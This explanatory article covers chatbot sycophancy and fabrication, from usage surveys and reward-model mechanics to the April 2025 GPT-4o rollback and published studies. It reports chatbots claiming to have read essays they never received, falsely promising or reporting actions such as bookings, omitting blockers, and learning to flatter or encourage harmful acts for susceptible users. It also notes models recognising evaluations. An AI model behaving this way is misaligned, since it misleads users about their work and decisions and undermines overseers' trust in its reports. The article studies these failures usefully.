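# Chatbots as advisers and confidants: flattering, invented and unreliable feedback

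## Why people ask chatbots for advice, and how a chatbot comes to flatter or invent

A chatbot is a program that answers messages in ordinary language. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people have used general chatbots such as ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini for office work, homework and web search. They have also asked chatbots questions they might once have asked an editor, a friend or a counsellor, such as whether an essay is any good, who was wrong in a quarrel, or whether to leave a job. Companion apps such as Replika sell the chatbot itself as a friend, partner or confidant.

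Some of the advice is mistaken, as human advice can be, but two other failures are harder for users to notice. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user more than the facts or merits warrant. Fabrication is output that has no basis but reads as fact, or as a report of something the chatbot did, such as comments on a text it never received. Both stem partly from how companies build chatbots.

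### How many people ask, and about what

ChatGPT had about 700 million users in July 2025. CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* reports 900 million weekly users in late February 2026, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users that September.

The most detailed public account of what people ask chatbots is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), by economists at OpenAI, Duke and Harvard. They drew one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations and had language models sort the messages by purpose and topic, so that no person read them. Messages unrelated to paid work made up 53% in June 2024 and 73% a year later. OpenAI's *2026Q1 update* (2026) reports that the share in early 2026 was in line with that trend.

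Most of this non-work use is not intimate. Only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection, and another 0.4% concerned games and role play. An earlier estimate had ranked therapy and companionship as the leading use of generative AI, but it relied on hand-labelled posts from sites such as Reddit and Quora, which Chatterji and colleagues think were unrepresentative. Still, 1.9% of the 2.6 billion messages consumers were sending each day in June 2025 is about 50 million. The true share may be somewhat higher, because the sample left out minors, people who had opted out of sharing their data, and deleted conversations, and people seem more likely to delete a conversation about a failing marriage than one about a recipe.

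Sorting messages by topic also hides much of the advice. A question about whether a business plan is sound falls under "practical guidance" or "writing", not under relationships. When sorted by purpose, 49% of messages were "Asking", defined as seeking information or clarification to inform a decision. About two-thirds of the writing requests were to edit, critique or translate the user's own text. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, a summary of the same research, concludes that people value the product "most as an advisor".

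Surveys count people instead of messages, and their results vary widely. In February 2026 the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 adults. One in ten reported using chatbots for emotional support and a smaller share for companionship, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Among adults under 30, one in five used them for emotional support, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). Among American teenagers, Pew found that 12% used them for emotional support or advice and 16% for casual conversation, according to Silberling's *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* (2026). The research institute RAND asked adolescents and young adults whether they sought a chatbot's advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed. AAPP's *Around 1 In 5 Young People Use AI Chatbots For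 Mental Health* reports that about 13% did in early 2025 and 19% in a later survey in November.

Surveys that ask broader questions find higher shares. KFF (2026), a health policy research group, found that 16% of US adults had used AI for mental health information or advice in the past year. Open Minds' *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress* reports that in a George Mason University survey of 507 adults, 53.6% used AI to help manage "stress, anxiety, or other mental health needs". Pew's one in ten is the safer figure for emotional support in the narrow sense, because its sample was ten times as large as George Mason's and it asked about such support more directly.

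Many people doubt that chatbots help, even though chatbots are heavily used. In a separate Pew survey of June 2026, 39% of adults said chatbots do more to hurt than to help people who use them for loneliness, while 19% said they do more to help, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* (2026). Adults under 30, the group most likely to seek such support, were no more hopeful, and 49% of them expected harm, according to Pew Research Center (2026).

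### The reasons people give

Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026), in *Generative Confidants*, followed 24 adults who used general chatbots for emotional support at least once a week. They kept diaries for two weeks, shared transcripts of their chats and then gave interviews. All 24 named convenience as a reason for using a chatbot. It answered at once and was available when friends were not; one participant called it the "quickest option". Most also had fewer social and privacy worries than they would with a person. The participants were mostly young people in British cities, and the researchers excluded anyone taking mental health medication. Because they were all regular users, the study explains why such users keep coming back but offers little evidence about people who tried a chatbot and gave it up.

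Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026), in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, found similar reasons in Reddit discussions: constant availability, anonymity, answers without judgment, and not feeling like a burden.

Cost matters too, though the evidence covers health advice in general, both physical and mental. In a KFF poll reported by DHInsights, about one in five US adults who take health questions to chatbots said they had no established relationship with a healthcare provider, and 19% said they could not afford care. HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026) reports a Gallup survey from late 2025 in which 27% of recent users said they did not want to pay for a doctor's visit and 14% said they were unable to.

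Two of these attractions have limits. Chatbots offer privacy from acquaintances, but the company still holds the conversation, and OpenAI's usage study relied on automated analysis of a million conversations. Freedom from judgment is welcome to someone who is ashamed or grieving, but a person deciding whether to resign may need a judgment. Volpato and colleagues also noticed in the transcripts that the chatbots' uniformly positive, personal and persuasive language appeared to build trust and to discourage users from remembering that they were talking to a machine.

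### How companies train a chatbot

Every chatbot runs on a large language model, a mathematical function that takes a string of text and returns a probability for each possible next word. The model actually works with tokens, pieces of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. The program picks a word, adds it to the string and repeats until the answer is complete. Chatterji and colleagues outline two stages of training.

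In pre-training, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, so that it gets better at predicting the next word. Given a question, the resulting model may continue with an answer or with more questions, depending on what usually follows such a passage.

Post-training turns the predictor into an assistant. The developer first fine-tunes it on questions paired with good example answers. The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, each answer receives a score called the reward signal, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For a problem in mathematics or programming, the score can come from checking the answer against the correct result. For a question with no answer key, it often comes from a second model that grades quality.

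One common grader is a preference model. People compare two answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer, and the developer trains the preference model to predict their choices. In the standard method it gives each answer a score r, and the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

When two answers have equal scores, people are equally likely to choose either one. The wider the gap, the more likely they are to choose the higher-scoring answer. The scores reflect what people chose, regardless of why.

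### One question, four bad answers

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she wants to quit her job in June to open a bakery, attaches her plan and asks whether she should do it. She has written in the plan that her savings of $24,000 will last a year, but at the living costs she lists, $3,000 a month, they will last only eight months.

A chatbot that divides wrongly and answers "six months" has made an arithmetic error unrelated to her wishes. It would be just as likely to make that error if she had been hoping to stay in her job.

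If the chatbot accepts her figure of a year, but the same model answers eight months when given the two numbers without her story, it is being sycophantic about a fact. A tester can check for this by asking again with the user's hopes reversed, because a sycophantic answer changes with the hopes and a plain error usually doesn't.

The reply might also flatter her without saying anything false. It might call the resignation brave, tell her to trust herself and say her husband's doubts come from fear. This is social sycophancy, which means excessively affirming the user's actions, viewpoint or self-image, rather than agreeing with a false factual claim. Calculation can't reveal it, because nobody has the correct answer to "should I resign?".

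Finally, the upload may have failed, so that the model receives her message without the plan. If the reply still praises the careful pricing on page four, that praise is fabricated. It is also flattering, and the two often occur together, but an invented criticism of page four would be fabrication too.

Researchers have had trouble measuring social sycophancy because there are no correct answers to check a chatbot's replies against. In an early attempt, Cheng and colleagues defined it as excessive preservation of the user's positive self-image and counted five behaviours: validating feelings, siding with the user in moral conflicts, hedging, avoiding direct recommendations, and accepting the user's framing of the problem. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) instead measures sycophancy as readers perceive it. Over three studies, the researchers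 showed 877 people conversations between a user and a chatbot, had them rate the chatbot on a list of statements, and looked for ratings that rose and fell together. They dropped hedging and kept eight statements in three groups: uncritical agreement (supporting the user's view, never questioning an assumption), obsequiousness (excessive flattery, eagerness to please) and excitement about the conversation.

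### Why training favours agreement

People tend to like agreement, and a preference model learns what people like, even when the preference is slight. For example, if raters choose an agreeable answer over an equally well-written candid one 55% of the time, the formula above gives the agreeable answer a score that is higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2.

Reinforcement learning magnifies that small lead. Developers usually limit this with a penalty, of weight β, for departing from the model's earlier behaviour. In the standard version, training to the optimum would multiply the odds of the agreeable answer by e^(0.2/β). If β is 0.1, the factor is about 7.4, so a model that used to give the agreeable answer half the time would give it 88% of the time. These numbers are only an illustration, and real scores also reward accuracy, clarity and much else. But a slight preference among raters can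 still make a model flatter users habitually, even if no one at the company asked for flattery.

Answers to questions about a user's life are the most exposed to the pressure to agree. Training can penalise a wrong sum by checking it against the correct result, which works against that pressure. There is no such check on whether a resignation is wise, so raters' approval matters more. Raters also know a quarrel or plan only from the user's description, so they cannot tell when a sympathetic answer is unfair to, for example, a husband whose side they never heard.

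The ratings that Rehani and colleagues gathered suggest that people like some forms of flattery more than others. Excitement went with favourable impressions of the chatbot and obsequiousness with unfavourable ones, while uncritical agreement had mixed associations. If the people who rate answers during a chatbot's training react the same way, they will mark down gushing praise when they recognise it but let quiet agreement pass, so quiet agreement would be more likely to persist. In the first of the three studies, chatbots discussed stressful events without being told to flatter, and they disagreed so rarely that the researchers had to set aside the statements about disagreement. Obvious flattery can also get through training, and OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because of it.

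### Why a model reports things that did not happen

Fabrication starts with pre-training, in which a model learns which words tend to follow which. From this it learns what a review of a business plan sounds like: a compliment on the concept, a worry about cash flow, a remark about a particular page. When a message asks for comments on an attached plan, such text is the likely continuation even if the attachment is missing, because comments usually follow a request for them.

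A person asked about a missing file would look for it and find nothing, but a model has no separate step for looking. The software gives it the message, the text of any attachment and the contents of any web page as one string. If a link fails to open or a long document is cut short, the string is just shorter. Next-word prediction works the same way whether the model is describing a text it received or making up a plausible description of one it didn't.

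Post-training can teach a model to reply that no file came through, if the examples and scoring cover such cases. It can also make the problem worse, because a rater who does not check whether there was a file may well prefer a detailed, confident review to a short note saying the file is missing. The same holds for other claims that a user cannot easily verify, such as a claim to have contacted someone or filed a complaint.

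### Warmth and flattery

A friendly answer is not necessarily sycophantic. Warmth shows in patience, a kind tone and attention to what the person feels, whereas flattery changes the chatbot's assessment. A chatbot could tell the would-be baker that her job sounds exhausting and that wanting to leave makes sense, and still tell her that her savings will run out in eight months, not twelve.

It is less clear whether designers can separate warmth from flattery in practice. Rehani and colleagues found that readers who judged a chatbot more empathetic also tended to judge it more sycophantic, and they suggest that the warmth people want from AI "may be precisely what makes it sycophantic". Their evidence does not show this. In the second study, which established the scale, the chatbots were told either to agree and flatter or to challenge the user. None were told to be kind while disagreeing,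 which would test the claim. The participants were also reading other people's conversations, and readers may notice flattery that the person being flattered would mistake for understanding.

### Terms used in the experiments

Surveys and usage counts cannot show how chatbots affect people. If frequent users are lonelier than others, the chatbot may have made them lonelier, or lonely people may have turned to it for company. To separate these explanations, researchers randomly assign some people to use a chatbot and others to do something else. The groups then differ at the start only by chance, so a later difference too large for chance to explain comes from what they were assigned to do.

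Researchers who measure twenty outcomes will probably find a difference in one of them by chance, and can then present it as what they were looking for. Preregistration guards against this by having them publish their hypotheses and planned analysis before they see the data, so readers can tell a prediction from a discovery made afterwards.

An effect size expresses how large a difference is. The common measure, d, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. If one group averages 53 on a loneliness scale, another averages 50 and the standard deviation is 15, then d is 0.2. By convention, about 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. With typical bell-shaped scores, a random member of the higher group outscores a random member of the lower group 56% of the time when d is 0.2 and 71% of the time when it is 0.8, compared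 with 50% when the groups don't differ. A small effect can still matter across a billion users, though it predicts little about any one of them.

Companies also run experiments, called A/B tests, in which some users receive a new version of the chatbot while others keep the old one. The company then compares the two groups' ratings and engagement metrics, such as daily returns, messages sent or time spent. The groups can be assigned as soundly as in any clinical trial, but the test measures whether people liked the chatbot and came back to it, not whether its advice was good. A baker who is told that her business plan is brilliant may rate the chatbot highly and keep using it months before the plan fails and her money runs out.

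## A writer's essays: feedback on work the chatbot had not read

In 2025 Amanda Guinzburg, a writer and photographer in New York, asked ChatGPT to help her choose several of her essays to link to in a query letter, the short pitch an author sends to a literary agent. Guinzburg's *Diabolus Ex Machina* (2025), published in her newsletter *Everything Is a Wave*, presents the conversation as unedited screenshots.

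ChatGPT recommended some of the essays and explained its choices. One of its replies confused Guinzburg, so she asked whether it was really reading them. It answered, "I am actually reading them - every word." She then pointed out that some of its quotations did not appear in her work. ChatGPT replied that it had "messed up" and had made assumptions about the piece because it could not access the full text. Its next attempt was just as wrong, and it then said, "I didn't read the piece and I pretended I had." The conversation continued in the same way, and Guinzburg compared it to an episode of *Black Mirror*, a television series about technology going wrong.

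Clegg (2025), in *AIer, AIer, pants on fire*, retold the exchange in this order and warned that he did not know Guinzburg and could not verify her account. The warning is fair, because screenshots are easy to fake. But other writers have described much the same thing, and one of them tried to reproduce it.

### One essay, three reviews

That writer, who signs himself Nicholas, had read an account, almost certainly Guinzburg's. In *When The Oracle Lies*, he describes giving ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) a link to his essay "Overdrawn at the Memory Bank" and asking for an analysis. The link led to an intermediate page that hid the essay's text.

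ChatGPT replied that it had "pulled the article from Substack", the site that hosts his newsletter. It then discussed his treatment of a 1984 television film starring Raúl Juliá. His essay has the same title as the film but does not mention it. ChatGPT also listed strengths in his analysis and ways to develop it further, and its summary had source tags for his newsletter, Wikipedia and YouTube.

When Nicholas objected, ChatGPT apologised for guessing from the title and said it had now read the real piece. Its new review described a raw, personal essay about memory and grief, including the loss of his brother, though he has never had one.

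He then pasted the whole essay into the conversation. This time ChatGPT correctly said it was about how hollow it can feel to create an app instantly with AI. Nicholas thought the review was fawning but acceptable.

In this one conversation, which was not a controlled experiment, the chatbot apologized when the writer objected, then invented different feedback. Its review became accurate only once the text was in the conversation.

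### What happens when a link does not open

A model that receives a link but not the page's text can still write a review. The text may be missing because the page is behind a paywall or sign-up screen, the address is wrong, or the site blocks bots.

In an earlier case, from May 2024, Nilay Patel, editor of the technology site The Verge, pasted the address of one of his own articles into ChatGPT and got an entirely invented summary. As Willison explains in *Nilay Patel reports a hallucinated ChatGPT summary of his own article*, The Verge had barred ChatGPT's browser in its robots.txt, a file that tells automated visitors which pages to leave alone, so the model had only the address to work from.

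A web address can reveal what an essay is about, because many sites build it from the headline. The model may also have the author's name, the request and anything the user wrote earlier in the conversation. Guinzburg's request, for example, made clear that the pieces were essays by a writer looking for an agent. A model can use these clues to produce remarks about voice, honesty and structure that fit many personal essays. An author who reads "emotionally raw" will think of a particular paragraph and assume the chatbot noticed it.

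The details that don't fit come from the same guessing. Given the words "memory" and "overdrawn", and told that the film was the wrong guess, a model may well guess grief next, and an essay about grief could plausibly mention a dead brother. Nicholas could see at once that this was false, but someone who had asked for a summary of another person's essay would have had no reason to doubt it.

Sometimes the software gives the model an error message indicating that the page is missing, but the model may still write a review.

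### Why the apology proves nothing

When a person admits to not having read something and promises to read it now, the promise has some value because the person can keep it. ChatGPT's apology to Nicholas did not give it access to the linked essay, so its next answer drew on the same title as before, plus his complaint.

The apology is also a likely continuation of the conversation, because apologies usually follow accusations of carelessness, particularly in a model whose training has rewarded politeness and agreement. A user who wrongly accused a chatbot of skipping a text it had received might well get an apology. "I didn't read the piece" was apparently true in Guinzburg's case, but the model produced it by the same process as its earlier claim to have read "every word", so the admission is no better a guide to whether the next answer has any basis.

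A chatbot's explanations of its errors are just as weak. The Scholarly Kitchen (2023), a blog about academic publishing, describes a conversation in which ChatGPT invented a study about tweets and citations. When asked how it had made the mistake, ChatGPT replied that its knowledge stopped in 2021 and that it could not access more recent research. Old data might explain why a chatbot misses a new study, but not why it describes one that doesn't exist. Unless the conversation includes a record of what the software did, a model asked about its own error can only produce a plausible account.

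Chatbots also make false claims about work in progress. In *Is Your New Proofreader Out To Destroy Humankind?*, a writer named Tim describes confronting ChatGPT over proofreading that it had apparently not done. When he told it to do the edits immediately, it finished in under five minutes. Similarly, ChatGPT falsely promised another user, Allan Brooks, that it would report itself to OpenAI.

### How often models describe what is not there

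Anecdotes show that a failure happens, but not how often. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), the launch report for that model, includes a test of how often models answer questions about missing images. OpenAI took questions about charts from a set called CharXiv and removed the charts. The only correct response was to point out that there was no image, so nobody had to judge the quality of the answers. The older model o3 answered confidently 86.7% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 9% of the time.

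OpenAI attributes this behaviour to the way models are rewarded in training. Models that reason at length before answering may learn to say they completed a task when they did not, or to sound more certain than they should, because doing so earns a higher score.

Suppose a question about a chart has four possible answers, and the right one scores one point while anything else scores zero. A blind guess scores a quarter of a point on average and "I can't see the chart" scores zero, so training favours the guess. If a wrong answer instead loses k points, a guess scores 0.25 − 0.75k on average, and admitting ignorance is better once k is more than one third. Real training is more complicated, but the example suggests that developers can reduce made-up answers by changing what they reward.

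The 86.7% figure comes from a test built to provoke the failure, not from ordinary use. To estimate how often ChatGPT deceives users in ordinary use, OpenAI examined a large set of conversations representative of its traffic and found deception in 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's when it was reasoning. "Deception" here covers invented readings and other false accounts of what the model did or could do. If each response carried the same risk independently, someone who received 50 responses would have about a 65% chance of getting at least one deceptive response at GPT-5's rate and about a 91% chance at o3's. The failures probably cluster in certain tasks, such as those with broken links, so some users would get several deceptive responses and many would get none.

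These figures also leave out GPT-4o, the model Nicholas used. OpenAI ran the missing-chart comparison on o3 and GPT-5 only.

Progress since then has been uneven. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that in two tests the new models failed more often than an earlier model to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the accompanying safety report, relays that the earlier model was GPT-6 Astra, released two months before, and that the new models did about as well on most other alignment tests.

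An omission of this kind can be harder to notice than an invented essay. If a novelist uploads twelve chapters and the ninth fails to load, a chatbot could give sound comments on the other eleven without mentioning the missing one. The novelist would then wrongly conclude that chapter nine had no problems.

OpenAI now gives such failures their own headings in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists a test with a broken search tool among its checks for deceptive interactions with users, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception". But the tests may be getting less reliable. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising that it was being evaluated. A model that behaves better when it detects a test would report missing files more faithfully during tests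 than in conversations with users.

### Praise for work the chatbot did receive

Pasting in the text lets a chatbot review the actual work, but does not stop it from flattering the writer. A reader who commented on *When The Oracle Lies* had also received invented reviews based on a title, and now pastes in each newsletter before publishing it and asks ChatGPT to find typing errors and weaknesses in the argument. The reader finds this "slightly helpful", but ChatGPT keeps offering assurances of genius despite requests to stop.

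In OpenAI's own tests, the rate of sycophantic replies to prompts designed to draw them out fell from 14.5% to less than 6% with GPT-5. The tests didn't measure how much too generous a chatbot is about an ordinary manuscript. To measure that, researchers would need experts to mark the same manuscripts, and would then need to compare the experts' marks with the chatbot's, both in how high they are and in how they rank the manuscripts.

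Suppose an experienced editor scores five essays 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 out of ten, and a chatbot scores the same essays 7, 7.5, 8, 8.5 and 9. The two agree on the order, and their correlation, a standard measure of agreement, is 1. Yet the chatbot's scores are two points higher on average. The weakest essay, which most needs revision, is overrated by three points, and the strongest by only one.

A chatbot that marked in this way would be useful for Guinzburg's original question, which of several essays to send, if it had the essays. It would be a poor guide to whether any of them was ready for an agent, so a high correlation with expert marks cannot show that a chatbot's praise is deserved. Some users also ask Claude to infer their intelligence from their writing, which adds a guess about the author to its judgement of the writing.

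### Costs, benefits and blame

These writers mostly report wasted time and lost trust. Another reader of *When The Oracle Lies* complained that ChatGPT's repeated apologies took up more time and that the errors continued after them. Larger losses are easy to foresee, though none of these accounts describes one. An agent may read a query letter only once, so an author who links to a weaker essay because of an invented review could lose that chance without learning why. Invented criticism could also lead a writer to cut a passage that worked. Undeserved praise could persuade someone to submit a manuscript too early, and a writer who was rejected without comments would not learn of the mistake.

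Guinzburg and Nicholas could also spot the inventions more easily than most users, because they had written the essays. People who want a summary of a lease or a medical report often ask for one because they haven't read it closely, and they could easily miss an invented clause or result.

The evidence of benefit in these accounts is equally informal. Nicholas got an accurate description of his essay once he had pasted it in, Tim got his edits, and the newsletter writer found some of the comments on errors and structure useful. In all three cases, the chatbot had been given the text. An author can also check the results of such tasks, for example by looking at a supposed typing error to see whether it is one.

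People disagree about who is at fault when the chatbot does not have the text. When the journalist Sam Coates posted a similar case, commenters blamed him for being shocked, because they thought a language model could be expected to behave this way. Clegg thinks they missed the point, because such a tool is dangerous however well its critics understand it. Nicholas concedes that he arguably misused ChatGPT by giving it a link it could not read. But he notes that it readily alerts him when a request runs into its copyright limits, so it could also have alerted him that it could not read the page.

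OpenAI's missing-chart test supports Clegg and Nicholas. GPT-5 described the absent charts far less often than o3, but the rates should have been similar if invention were simply what language models do. The drop suggests that developers have considerable control over the failure, though users still have to protect themselves from the inventions that remain.

### Checks a user can make

Asking a chatbot whether it has read a text is not a useful check. When Guinzburg asked, the chatbot gave a false answer. Source tags are not enough either, since Nicholas's first review had them.

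Pasting in the text is safer than sending a link. The user can then ask for exact quotations, one sentence each from the beginning, the middle and the end. The user should search for each sentence in the original file, because ChatGPT also gave Guinzburg quotations that it had invented. A model that had only the title would be very unlikely to guess the exact wording. Even if it could guess each word correctly half the time, which is generous, its chance of reproducing a particular twelve-word sentence would be 1 in 4,096. Sentences from the end matter most with long documents, since software may cut off whatever exceeds its limit. For a set of files, the user can ask for a quotation from each one.

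The check is weaker for published work, which may appear in a model's training data or search results. A user can then run a small version of OpenAI's test by asking about something that isn't in the text, such as the lighthouse scene in an essay that has no lighthouse. If the chatbot discusses the scene, it is making it up, whether or not it has the essay.

If the chatbot invents a review of a text it has not read, pasting the text into a new conversation is better than arguing. The old conversation still contains the invented review, and the model will continue from it.

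If a chatbot quotes an essay correctly, it has received the text, but its judgment may still be poor. To reduce flattery, a writer can present the essay as a stranger's and ask for the three weakest passages, each quoted, with a reason. To choose between essays, the writer can ask for a ranking, then repeat the request in a new conversation with the essays in a different order. If the winner changes with the order, the chatbot has given no good reason to prefer either one.

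## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: how user ratings trained flattery

On Thursday 24 April 2025 OpenAI began giving ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind the chatbot, and it finished the rollout on Friday. The company expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it. Staff monitored feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions that precede every conversation. This quickly reduced much of the problem. On Monday 28 April OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

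These dates come from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), posted on 2 May. OpenAI had posted a shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April. At that time 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so a change to one model's personality affected a very large number of conversations at once.

OpenAI acknowledged that, besides flattering users, the new version had been "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions" and reinforcing negative emotions. In one experiment ChatGPT applauded acute psychotic episodes, according to The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update*. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* relays a case from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, which ChatGPT supplied. Both examples come from people testing the chatbot,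 and OpenAI's posts do not estimate how many people in real distress received similar replies.

### A reward for being liked

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals. Different signals reflect whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. The company gives each signal a weight, and the weights determine which kinds of answer become more common.

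The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. This was reasonable to try because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer. The update also changed how the model used memory (information from a user's earlier conversations) and added fresher data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

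An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a user asks whether to lend his savings to a friend, and the model can give a candid reply or a flattering one. The candid reply scores 0.7 on the primary signal and 0.5 on thumbs. The flattering reply scores 0.4 on the primary signal and 0.9 on thumbs. If thumbs carry a share w of the total weight, the combined scores are

candid: 0.7(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.7 − 0.2w

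flattering: 0.4(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.4 + 0.5w

| Weight on thumbs | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 25% | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| 43% | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.65 |

The candid reply scores higher as long as thumbs ratings make up less than three-sevenths of the weight (about 43%). A small change near that point reverses the result, since the candid reply leads by 0.62 to 0.60 at 40% but trails at 45%.

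The same numbers can illustrate OpenAI's remark that each change had looked beneficial individually. Suppose engineers test a 40% weight on thumbs alone, and the candid reply still scores higher. Suppose a separate change raises the flattering reply's score on the primary signal from 0.4 to 0.45. Without any thumbs reward, the candid reply again scores higher, by 0.70 to 0.45. With both changes, the flattering reply scores 0.63 and the candid one 0.62.

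Users can also rate a reply before they know how its advice turns out. A woman whom ChatGPT has encouraged to send her sister an angry message can click thumbs-up before the sister has read it. In its first post about the update, OpenAI blamed the flattery on too much attention to short-term feedback of this kind. Anthropic later found that users gave thumbs-up more often in Claude conversations that risked distorting their judgment.

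### Why the review did not stop it

Before its release, the new version generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests, which used fixed sets of questions and included tests of behaviour. Safety tests could block a launch, but they focused on malicious users and on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. None of the tests used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

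OpenAI also ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. This was much weaker evidence than it appeared, because the test relied on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and the update had trained the model partly on those same ratings. If flattery raised the score in training, it would tend to raise it in the test too. With the invented numbers above, the A/B test would show the thumbs-up score rising from 0.5 to 0.9 but would not show that the advice had become worse.

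The only warning came from the experienced staff whom OpenAI asks to talk with each new model before release, a step it calls "vibe checks". Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy in particular, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style, but several thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the favourable numbers. It launched the update, a decision it described in May as "the wrong call".

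Willison (2025), in a commentary also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, considers this the biggest mistake of the episode. He has a good case, though it is easier to make in hindsight. A large company cannot cancel a release every time a tester finds a model slightly odd, and because OpenAI had not measured sycophancy, the testers had no score to weigh against the A/B test results.

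### Raters had favoured some flattery before

Researchers had studied the problem well before the update. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants commented more favourably on an argument, a poem or a mathematical solution when a user claimed to like it or to have written it, and more harshly on the same text when the user claimed to dislike it. They also gave up correct answers when a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of the questions.

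To find out whether human ratings encouraged this, the researchers examined 15,000 pairs of answers from the data that Anthropic used to train preference models. GPT-4 labelled how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as whether one was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature affected which answer people preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of preference, but raters rewarded truthfulness too, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. The preference for agreement was therefore modest, though training can amplify a preference of about that size into a habit.

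The team then tested the preference model used to train Claude 2. They collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote a user message stating each one. The preference model scored a sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. This comparison favoured the sycophantic replies, because the bare corrections gave no explanation, while the researchers had picked each sycophantic reply as the most convincing of 4,096 attempts. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the preference model usually scored it higher. But for the hardest misconceptions, it still scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time.

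People did somewhat better in the same comparison but also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. The raters did not hold the false beliefs themselves, so they had no pride at stake, and they could not look anything up. They seem to have chosen some sycophantic replies simply because they were persuasive. A ChatGPT user who rates an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down often has the same difficulty checking it, and may also want to hear that he is right.

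Training with such a preference model has mixed effects on sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues told a model to flatter, then used the Claude 2 preference model to pick the best of 4,096 replies. On the hardest misconceptions, the chosen reply was still sycophantic about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% when the replies were picked by an ideal judge that always preferred the truth. During its reinforcement learning, Claude 2 came to give more biased feedback and repeat users' mistakes more often. In a separate experiment, however, selecting replies with the same preference model made some kinds of sycophancy less common. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so the researchers suspect that earlier stages of training also contributed.

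### Training on simulated thumbs

In November 2024, five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what happens when developers train a model directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. After each round, the researchers trained the model on these ratings and repeated the process with the updated model.

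The study used four settings. In the first, users described a temptation, such as drugs or theft, and rewarded the model for encouraging them. In the second, users were undecided about a harmful act and tended to give better ratings later if they went ahead with it. In the third, users discussed politics and rewarded the model for agreeing with them. In the fourth, the model tried to book a ticket, the booking software failed, and users reacted badly when the model told them about the error.

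The model learned harmful behaviour in all four settings within a few rounds. It encouraged users to give in to temptations, left out the drawbacks of harmful acts and agreed with extreme political views. In the booking setting, the ratings also encouraged fabrication. Users could not see that the software had failed, so the model learned to tell them falsely that it had booked their tickets.

Not all ordinary users would reward encouragement to take drugs, so the researchers ran a version in which only 2% of the simulated users did and the rest preferred sound advice. The model learned to distinguish the two groups using descriptions of their character and past behaviour. It gave harmful encouragement to the susceptible users and appropriate advice to nearly everyone else.

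A company that looked at average ratings could easily miss this. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that the average thumbs score is 0.5 and that a model raises it to 0.9 among the susceptible 2% of users. The overall average would rise by only 0.008. Standard tests did not reveal it either. Williams and colleagues ran the sycophancy tests from Sharma's study on the model trained with 2% susceptible users, and it scored no differently from the original model.

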